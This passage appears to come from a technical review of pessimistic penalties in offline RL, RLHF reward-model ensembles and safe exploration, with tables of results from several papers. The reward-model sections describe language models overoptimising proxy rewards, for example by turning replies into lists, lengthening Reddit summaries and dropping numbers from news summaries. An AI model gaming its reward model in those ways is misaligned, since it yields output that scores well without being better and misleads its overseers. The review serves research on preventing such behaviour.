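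Penalties and long rollouts can also work together, as they did for Lu and colleagues. Ni and colleagues' ADM-v2 runs rollouts to the end of the task and adds a penalty. Its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could harm performance when it was weak.

### The same models with and without a penalty

Ni and colleagues then penalised NEUBAY's imagined rewards in proportion to the disagreement between models and changed nothing else, which isolates the penalty's effect. The table covers the 28 datasets on which NEUBAY could learn something.

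| Datasets | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running robots (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made almost no difference on the D4RL robot tasks, and large ones hurt performance. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty ruined performance. The test somewhat favours using no penalty (λ = 0), because Ni and colleagues had chosen NEUBAY's other settings for that version.

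The averages also hide some large gains. A λ of 0.2 raised hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8, and a λ of 0.04 raised hopper-random from 24.5 to 48.2. Picking the best λ for each D4RL robot dataset would raise the average from 80.1 to 86.8, but nearly all of that increase comes from these two. This choice also requires knowing the best λ in advance, and taking the highest of five noisy scores exaggerates the gain.

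NEUBAY also uses some pessimism. Its training targets use the lower of two value estimates, drawn from ten networks. Ni and colleagues regard this as ordinary protection against overestimation rather than explicit conservatism. Their alternative, SAC, also takes the lower of two estimates and averaged about 70 on the D4RL robots. The table therefore shows that most tasks didn't need a penalty on the model, but it can't show whether plain averages would also be enough for the values.

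Test-time adaptation explains less of NEUBAY's success than the bandit might suggest. A version without memory scored 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks and 66.8 on the NeoRL ones, where it slightly beat the full method. But in the mazes, where the policy cannot see the layout and has to infer it along the way, removing memory cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

### Where conservative methods still win

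NEUBAY had the highest score that Ni and colleagues list on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. They call it competitive with the leading conservative methods, which penalise or avoid what the data do not cover. But its average was lower than the best conservative method's in every group: 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL robots, 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 for the best model-based method on the robotic hand, and 28.9 against 64.9 in the mazes.

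The results depended heavily on the data:

| Kind of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A score counts as "among the best" here if a statistical test could not distinguish it from the highest score. More variable results are more likely to meet this standard. On hopper-random, for example, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 and the best score was 33.4, but NEUBAY's standard deviation was 28.5, so the test could not distinguish the two.

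The pattern partly matches the bandit. If the recorded behaviour is poor, there is more to gain from departing from it. When the data show fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations, a conservative method benefits from staying close to that behaviour, while NEUBAY's models have too little data to predict what happens elsewhere. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality or moderately broad data and suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

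A conservative method's success doesn't always show that penalising the world model helps, though. LEQ, the best method in the mazes, is pessimistic about values, which it trains towards the lower end of the estimated returns. Penalising the models' disagreement in the mazes made NEUBAY much worse.

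## Do cautious reward-model ensembles beat plain averages?

Penalising disagreement between reward models has beaten the plain average mainly in reinforcement learning, with reward models that were small or trained on noisy labels. In best-of-n selection the two methods usually perform similarly, and on human preference data the average more often performs better.

### Two ways to use a reward model

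Best-of-n selection only chooses among a language model's answers and leaves the model itself unchanged. A larger n gives the reward model more influence over the result. Researchers measure this influence by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. The usual formula for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a divergence of 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. The divergence grows more slowly than the computation, which is proportional to n. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

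Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In PPO, the standard algorithm, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and many small updates make the high-scoring answers more likely. The KL penalty lowers each score by

KL weight × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the initial model)

If training has made an answer ten times as likely, a KL weight of 0.01 subtracts 0.02 from its score, and a weight of 0.2 subtracts 0.46.

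Training can lead the model to write answers that it would almost never have written before, and reward models score such answers unreliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the answers written during training by whether each token was plausible given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a stronger reference model in 75.9% of comparisons when the answers passed this test, but in only 58.1% when they failed it, where guessing would give 50%. The share of answers that failed grew during training.

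### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

People can't rate millions of answers, so researchers often use a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, a method Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023. This "gold" model labels the preference data, smaller "proxy" models learn from those labels, and the system then optimises the proxies' scores. Overoptimisation begins where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers can see by plotting both scores against the KL divergence.

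The advantage is that the true score of every answer is known exactly, but the gold model has flaws of its own, so a trick that inflates both its scores and the proxies' scores will go unnoticed.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. A second version of the dataset had 25% of these labels flipped, because human raters disagree at about that rate. The trained proxies picked the right answer in 60–75% of held-out comparisons.

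### Best-of-n with 12,500 answers

Without label noise, the mean of five proxies, their minimum and a variance penalty all gained up to about 30% over a single proxy, and none overoptimised. With noisy labels, the gains reached about 75%, but only the mean began to overoptimise as the number of answers grew.

These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a model trained only on comparisons. A score of 0.7 is 75% higher than a score of 0.4, but if we add 1 to both, the first is only 21% higher.

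Win rates avoid this problem. The next table gives the share of prompts on which each rule's answer got a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer. All results use noisy labels, and the variance penalty has λ = 0.5.

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
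| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement over a single model came from averaging. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the size used in the main experiments, the penalty added only 0.4 points to the mean's win rate, even though optimising against the mean had already led to overoptimisation. In PPO the penalty added 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest proxies the mean barely beat a single model.

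### Reinforcement learning at different KL weights

In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance led to higher final gold scores than using the mean or a single proxy, but still caused some overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped this with almost no loss of performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably. The cautious rules matched or beat the single proxy at every KL weight, with the largest advantage at small weights.

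With noisy labels, the mean also needed a stronger KL penalty to reach its best final result, with a weight of 0.1 compared with 0.01 for the cautious rules.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies' scores differed during training. When the language model trained on their mean score, the variance between them almost tripled without label noise and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with it. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%. This fits the idea that a model trained on the mean learns to exploit whichever proxy scores its outputs too high. But a variance penalty would hold the variance down even if variance had nothing to do with error, so the gold scores are better evidence.

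The results did not depend on careful tuning of the ensemble. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and four proxies did about as well as five, although three did noticeably worse. The benefits also held with 35% label noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

### Twenty-five reward models trained on human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about caution in *Helping or Herding?*. Their three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), replying as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preference data. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times.

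This let them build two kinds of ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model, as the proxies of Coste and colleagues did. Members of a pretraining ensemble come from separate pretraining runs and differ more. On the two preference datasets, models of the same size had almost equal accuracy on held-out data, but they often gave different responses the top score in best-of-n. Given 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models scored the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

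The minimum score across an ensemble needed a correction before anyone could use it. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. Suppose one model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The mean is higher for A, and the minimum is higher for B. If the second model's scores were 10 and 11 instead, its preference would be the same and the mean would still be higher for A, but the minimum would now be higher for A too. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that pulls the sum of each pair of scores towards zero. The mean doesn't need this, because a constant changes every answer's mean by the same amount.

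The next table gives best-of-n results for pretraining ensembles of five, with 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary one from the language model. The lower confidence bound (LCB) uses λ = 1.

| Task and reward-model size | Single | Mean | LCB | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
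| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The mean was best in five of the six rows, and the minimum was below the LCB in all of them. A cautious rule beat the mean only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, by one point. The differences between rules are small, and the gain from using an ensemble at all is larger.

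Which reward models are in an ensemble could matter more than how their scores are combined. For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, a single model had a win rate of 85.3%, and the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble had 87.3%. Using a pretraining ensemble instead raised the win rate to 90%.

### Caution did not prevent overoptimisation

For their reinforcement learning experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model for each KL weight until it had roughly converged. The table gives the larger reward model's score for assistant replies when the ensemble members had 220 million parameters.

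| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, LCB | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, LCB | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The score falls in every row when the KL weight is halved, which shows overoptimisation. The LCB reduced the fall slightly in the fine-tuning ensemble but made it worse in the pretraining ensemble. Averaging separately pretrained models protected best against overoptimisation. Pretraining ensembles with larger members did not show this decline under any of the rules.

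The larger reward model may have missed some of the damage because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare answers. Its comparisons again favoured the ensembles' answers over those chosen by single reward models, but they showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model had detected.

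Some tricks got high scores from every ensemble member. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with about 50% of replies after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. News summaries, which the reward model scored for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members produced the same shifts. A penalty on disagreement misses such shared errors. Gleave and Irving had already suggested that shared pretraining explained their own disappointing results with ensembles.

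### A larger comparison in 2025

These early experiments used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* with five reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, and another model judged its answers against GPT-4o's. Before PPO, the language model won 14.6% of the time. The table gives each method's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and its highest win rate during PPO.

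| Reward used in training | RewardBench accuracy | Highest win rate | Step of highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The minimum beat the mean by 3.3 points here, and the variance penalty beat it by only 0.8. All three ensembles improved for longer than the single model, but two peaked at a lower win rate. Benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of peak win rate, since the mean had the highest accuracy and the lowest peak. Each win rate is the highest point on a training curve, which favours noisier curves, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

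PURM, the method Sun and colleagues propose, did best by a clear margin. It uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. For each answer's reward, the model predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The penalty is λ times the average overlap between this curve and the curves of other answers. At λ = 0, PURM performed about the same as an ordinary reward model, and λ = 10 gave the improvement in the table. At λ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy.

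This comparison isolates the effect of a penalty, but the penalty is not purely pessimistic. Suppose all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, an answer with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while an answer with a mean four points higher has an overlap of about 0.14. With λ = 10, the higher-scoring answer is penalized by 1.4 instead of 10, so its lead grows from 4 points to 12.6. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is closer to an LCB, worked less well.

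### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Other recent methods penalise an answer for being unlike the training data, whether or not several models disagree about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply this to best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network reproduces these features poorly for unusual answers, and the size of its error is the penalty.

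They trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The problems have known answers, so no gold model was needed. The table shows accuracy when the system chose from 512 answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
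| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew. The penalty prevented nearly all of this decline. On the two harder benchmarks, however, ignoring the reward model worked better than correcting it. The reward model was evidently misleading there, and almost any sensible rule that relied on it less would have helped.

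Part of the gain came from ranking correctly formatted answers higher. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer did not state its result in the required form. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A simple format check might have caught some of these errors.

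The penalty also had to be heavy to help much. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on a common scale and varied the weight on the penalty from 0 to 1, where 1 means using the penalty alone. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at 512 answers by only about one point, and the best result came at 0.8. They used one reward model throughout because they judged that ensembles need too much compute, so the experiments don't show how well a plain average of several would have done.

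### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply.

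Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one version of the model on each. It generates answers using the lowest probability that any version gives, which favours text to which every version gives a reasonable probability. With enough versions, its win rate rose and then stayed level. Two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On that Llama model, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier methods of preventing overoptimisation in DPO. On a Mistral model, it was 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4%.

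Using more versions often made results worse because each had less data to learn from. Averaging over the same split would have the same problem, but an ensemble in which each member is trained on the full dataset would not.

A variant of PEPO comes close to testing the plain average. It replaces the lowest probability with the mean minus η times the standard deviation. In theory, η should be √(L − 1), where L is the number of versions, because that is the smallest value that guarantees a score no higher than the lowest version's. For three versions this is 1.41, but Barla and colleagues found that a much smaller value, such as 0.1, worked better. They don't report results for η = 0, the plain average, so we can't tell whether even the small penalty helped.

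### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the studies is how many answers the system chose from. Suppose one answer in 5,000 is bad but has a feature that one of five reward models badly overrates. Four models score it at 5 and the fifth at 15, so its mean is 7 and it beats a good answer that all five score at 6. Using the minimum score or penalising variance would reject it. A sample of 64 answers has about a 1% chance of containing such an answer, and a sample of 12,500 has about a 92% chance. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64, where averaging would rarely fail this way. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500, and even then they found overoptimisation hard to observe without label noise.

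The label noise itself probably matters too. Flipping labels at random made the proxies disagree much more from the start, which suggests that their individual errors were larger. A penalty on disagreement can catch such errors. But human raters also make systematic errors, such as slightly preferring longer summaries, and all the reward models can learn the same bias, which the penalty would miss.

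Reward-model size explains less. In best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues saw an advantage for caution only with their smallest models, which fits the idea that weak models have larger individual errors. But Coste and colleagues still gained about 7 points from the variance penalty in PPO with noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies.

Pretraining may matter more. With the smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, the LCB scored higher than the mean in all four comparisons using fine-tuning ensembles, but in only one of four using pretraining ensembles. These comparisons cover the two lightest KL weights on each preference task. There are only eight of them, and some are close, but they suggest that averaging more varied models removes much of the error that a penalty would otherwise catch.

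The five reward models of Sun and colleagues also shared one pretrained model, and the cautious rules again beat the mean in reinforcement learning. None of these explanations accounts for why the single model peaked higher than the mean of five, a result that contradicts both earlier studies.

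## What does pessimism add in safe exploration?

In safe exploration, a system learns by trying actions, some of which would break a safety limit. A pessimistic estimate can be worth having even if it doesn't increase the reward, because it may prevent violations. The most direct test found that pessimism reduced both violations and reward, but it covered only two small control problems. Most other comparisons change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of pessimism.

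In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the example of robots that should never injure people while they explore. Researchers usually assign a cost to unsafe events and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks, the usual limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The limit applies to the average, so one episode can have a cost of 50 if another has a cost of zero.

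### Two ways to respect a limit

The averaging rule allows a policy if its average predicted cost is within the limit. The pessimistic rule adds a margin for uncertainty before comparing. Suppose the limit is 25 and two untried policies both have a predicted cost of 20, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are 2 and 10. The averaging rule allows both, although the first has a 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit and the second has a 31% chance. A pessimistic rule that adds two standard deviations raises the estimates to 24 and 40, so it allows only the first.

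The earlier argument for posterior means may not hold here, because it depends on the chooser wanting only the highest expected reward. The optimizer's curse also applies to costs. A system that searches for high reward among policies that seem to meet the cost limit will tend to find policies whose costs it has underestimated.

Average-cost methods usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price p on cost. Training maximises

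reward − p × (cost − limit)

and p rises after each round in which the cost exceeded the limit and falls, though never below zero, after each round in which it did not.

Suppose policy A earns 30 at a cost of 65, and policy B earns 20 at a cost of 15. B scores higher once p exceeds 0.2. If p starts at zero, rises by 0.001 for each point of cost above 25, and falls by 0.001 for each point below, it rises by 0.04 after a round with A and falls by 0.01 after a round with B. The system uses A for at least five rounds before it switches to B. It then returns to A about one round in five, which keeps the long-run average cost at 25. The rounds with A would violate the limit of 25 even if the system knew both costs exactly, so a margin for uncertainty is not the only remedy.

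### How SafeOpt expands what it knows to be safe

SafeOpt is a method for tuning a system when each trial is expensive and a bad setting could do damage. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to the controllers of small drones, and other researchers have used it for deep brain stimulation. It looks for the setting with the highest performance f(x) without ever trying one whose performance is below a threshold h. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and repeats five steps, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out in detail:

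1. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far. This statistical model gives every setting x a mean estimate m(x) and a standard deviation s(x).
2. Compute a lower bound m(x) − βs(x) and an upper bound m(x) + βs(x), and keep any tighter bounds from earlier rounds.
3. Add a new setting to the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound of at least h + L × (distance from x), where L is the fastest rate at which f can change.
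4. Within the safe set, list the settings that could be the best and those that could help to expand the set, judging both by their upper bounds.
5. Try the listed setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

SafeOpt is therefore pessimistic about safety but optimistic about what is worth trying.

The multiplier β acts as the penalty weight. Suppose h = 0, L = 1 and the settings are 0.25 apart. The starting setting has an estimated performance of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 2, its lower bound is 0.6, which is high enough to certify two neighbours on each side as safe. With β = 10, its lower bound is −1, which is too low to certify any. The standard deviation would have to fall to 0.075 before the safe set could grow, which would take about seven times as much data at the starting setting.

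However, the narrower bound can be wrong. If the starting setting's true performance is 0.4, three standard deviations below the estimate, a setting 0.5 away that SafeOpt has certified as safe could perform at −0.1.

### Why nobody knows how wide the bound should be

The proof of safety needs bounds that hold for every setting and every round at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. One valid choice is

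β = B + (R/√v) × √(2 log(D/δ))

where R bounds the size of the noise, v is the noise variance that the model assumes, and D grows as the trials accumulate. B must be at least as large as the function's norm, a measure of how large and bumpy it is relative to the functions that the model expects.

Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to derive B from what an engineer would realistically know about a system. Published implementations set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. For example, if the norm is 10, this formula gives a valid β of at least 10.

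They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is how far the setting that looked best was above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest possible height above it. The last row shows their alternative, LoSBO.

| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
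|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Valid bounds removed every violation but lowered performance by six points, and doubling B lowered it by another six without improving safety. These figures probably understate the loss, because every run started on the same safe stretch as the best setting, so a run that never moved could still score fairly well.

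Violation rates also vary widely between functions. With β = 2, about 4% of all runs broke the limit, but on one function 29% did. Someone tuning a single machine can't know in advance which kind of function they have. Even the correct B protects against violations only if the rest of the model is right. Violations returned when Fiedler and colleagues set the model's length scale four times too long, which assumes a smoother function.

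The table shows what happens as pessimism increases, but it has no row for β = 0, which would judge safety by the mean alone. So we can't tell from the table how many violations the common choice of β = 2 prevents.

LoSBO drops the model's uncertainty from the safety check. If a trial at x returned the value y, the noise never exceeds E, and the slope of f never exceeds L, then f(x) is at least y − E, and a setting at distance r from x has a performance of at least y − E − Lr. LoSBO adds the setting if this bound is at least h. The rule is still pessimistic, but the margin comes from physical limits on noise and slope. The user can then tune β for speed, because it no longer affects safety. But the user has to know L and E, and Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions themselves, which nobody could do with a real machine.

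Later work has tried to estimate the norm from the trials. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a high bound makes the search too conservative and a low one may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that if a method needs the user to supply a bound on the norm, nobody can currently ensure its safety in practice.

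### What average-cost methods achieve

SafeOpt suits problems with a few adjustable numbers. For neural network policies, the standard methods control average cost. The Safety Gym baselines included two general-purpose algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO, which restricts each update to changes that should keep the expected cost within the limit. OpenAI was surprised to find that the Lagrangian methods did better than CPO. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods now dominate safe reinforcement learning without a world model.

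Constrained reinforcement learning methods often break the cost limit during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the Lagrange multiplier is still adapting. In the experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), PPO and TRPO with a multiplier kept exceeding the limit, and CPO often exceeded it too.

Part of this comes from the way the penalty weight changes during training, as in the example with policies A and B. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows an update rule from control engineering that damps swings in this weight. On a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, PPO broke the limit 90% of the time during training with the ordinary update rule and 50% with the new one. On a circling task, the rate fell from 47% to 21%. The new rule achieved this without a pessimistic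 estimate of safety violations, so comparing pessimism with a badly adjusted penalty weight will exaggerate what pessimism adds.

Recent benchmarks do little to separate the two effects. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) counts violations while eight algorithms train on industrial planning problems. The algorithms include CPO and several that adapt a Lagrange multiplier or a penalty. *CRAX* (2026) classifies a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. Its baselines include methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, raise a penalty after violations, or alternate between raising reward and cutting cost. None of these adds a margin for uncertainty about the cost.

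### A critic that overstates the risk

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network, the safety critic, to predict the probability that an action leads to a catastrophic failure. They reverse the penalty from CQL, the offline method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, so that it raises the predicted risk of the current policy's actions relative to recorded ones. The system draws actions from its policy until one has a predicted risk below a threshold. If none of 100 draws qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

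Across five tasks, including pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs, this cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. The reward was similar or higher, even compared with an algorithm that ignored safety. CPO and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks also reached nearly zero failures, but much later in training.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from pessimism, because the method also filters actions before taking them, which CPO does not. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the pessimistic term and found almost the same performance with all three, but they report no run with a weight of zero. A small amount of pessimism may be enough, or an ordinary critic with the same filter might have worked as well.

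Too much pessimism would cause the same paralysis as in SafeOpt. If the critic rated every action as too risky, the system would never act, which is why the method stops after 100 draws. A threshold of zero still did not eliminate failures, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

### Pessimistic world models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns from images in Safety Gym. LAMBDA draws five world models from an approximate posterior, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost. This makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It combines this pessimism with a Lagrange multiplier, so the two approaches are compatible.

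The next table gives averages over six tasks after the same number of training steps. Each column is scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. A final excess of 0 means the trained policy met the limit on every task.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.399 |
| PPO with multiplier | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
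| CPO | 0.697 | 0.389 | 0.642 |
| LAMBDA | 1.526 | 0 | 0.466 |

LAMBDA was the only method that met the limit on every task by the end, but it caused more harm while learning than either Lagrangian method. Its average return also depends heavily on one task with a four-legged robot, where it scored 5.4 and the others scored below zero. Without that task, the averages are 0.75 for LAMBDA and 0.98 for CPO, which broke the limit on all six tasks.

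These methods differ in much more than pessimism, since only LAMBDA learns a world model. As and colleagues also ran a version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models' predictions, and its policies were less safe and had lower returns. But averaging removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost. The drop in return may well have come from losing the optimism, which encourages exploration.

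### The same method with and without pessimism

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an algorithm that differ only in their pessimism. The standard version, also called ActSafe, first explores wherever its model is most uncertain, as long as the pessimistic cost is within the limit, and then pursues the reward. In the test, it had ten episodes to explore a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever it swung faster than a set speed, and the limit on that cost was zero. ActSafe simulated each plan several times, drawing outcomes from its Gaussian process model, and used the highest cost. The other version planned with only the model's mean prediction.

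ActSafe never broke the safety limit during learning, while the version without pessimism did, but ActSafe also ended with a lower reward. Pessimism is especially well suited to a limit that allows no violations, because a plan that runs right up to the permitted speed will break the limit if the model is even slightly wrong in the unsafe direction.

On the image-based Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe adds a tuned multiple of the disagreement between its world models to the predicted cost, much as MOPO subtracts a similar term from the reward. It had far fewer violations than LAMBDA and a slightly lower return. These results exclude a 200,000-step warm-up and any violations during it. Every method received this warm-up because an untrained network can't predict what is safe.

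Pessimism alone did not keep ActSafe within the cost limit. ActSafe normally enforces the limit with a log barrier, a term that grows steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's form of Lagrange multiplier, ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit throughout learning. The barrier may therefore account for part of ActSafe's advantage over LAMBDA.

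The ActSafe paper also imitates a move from simulation to reality by training ActSafe in one simulated environment and then changing the robot's motor and the floor's damping. Without the pessimism and the barrier, the move was not always safe. The paper describes pessimism as crucial in this setting but notes that it sometimes reduced the reward.

Staying within the limit can also speed up learning. In a harder version of the cart task, where rewards were rare, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX, a similar method without a safety constraint, needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to ActSafe having a smaller region to explore. A smaller region would help only when it contains the reward.

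## Does disagreement between models reveal their errors?

Penalties on ensemble spread often add little. This may be because spread measures the models' individual errors, which averaging already reduces, but not the errors they share. The algebra supports this explanation only under an assumption about how errors vary between options, and the experimental results are mixed.

### Shared and individual error

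How much this matters depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose each model's error has variance 1 and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. In Afrin and Shihab's split, the shared part of the error then has variance ρ and the individual part has variance 1 − ρ.

The error of an average of k models has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Subtracting the average score from each model's score cancels the shared part, so the expected variance across the models is

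(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

The two expressions always add up to 1. For five models they give:

| Correlation between models' errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Disagreement is highest where the average is most reliable. If an option from the top row and one from the bottom row had the same average score, a penalty on spread would favor the top-row option, even though its average has three times the error variance.

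The same trade-off holds for any single option, whatever the distribution of errors. The models' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their scores. If the models have the same average squared error on two options, their mean must be more accurate on the option they disagree about more.

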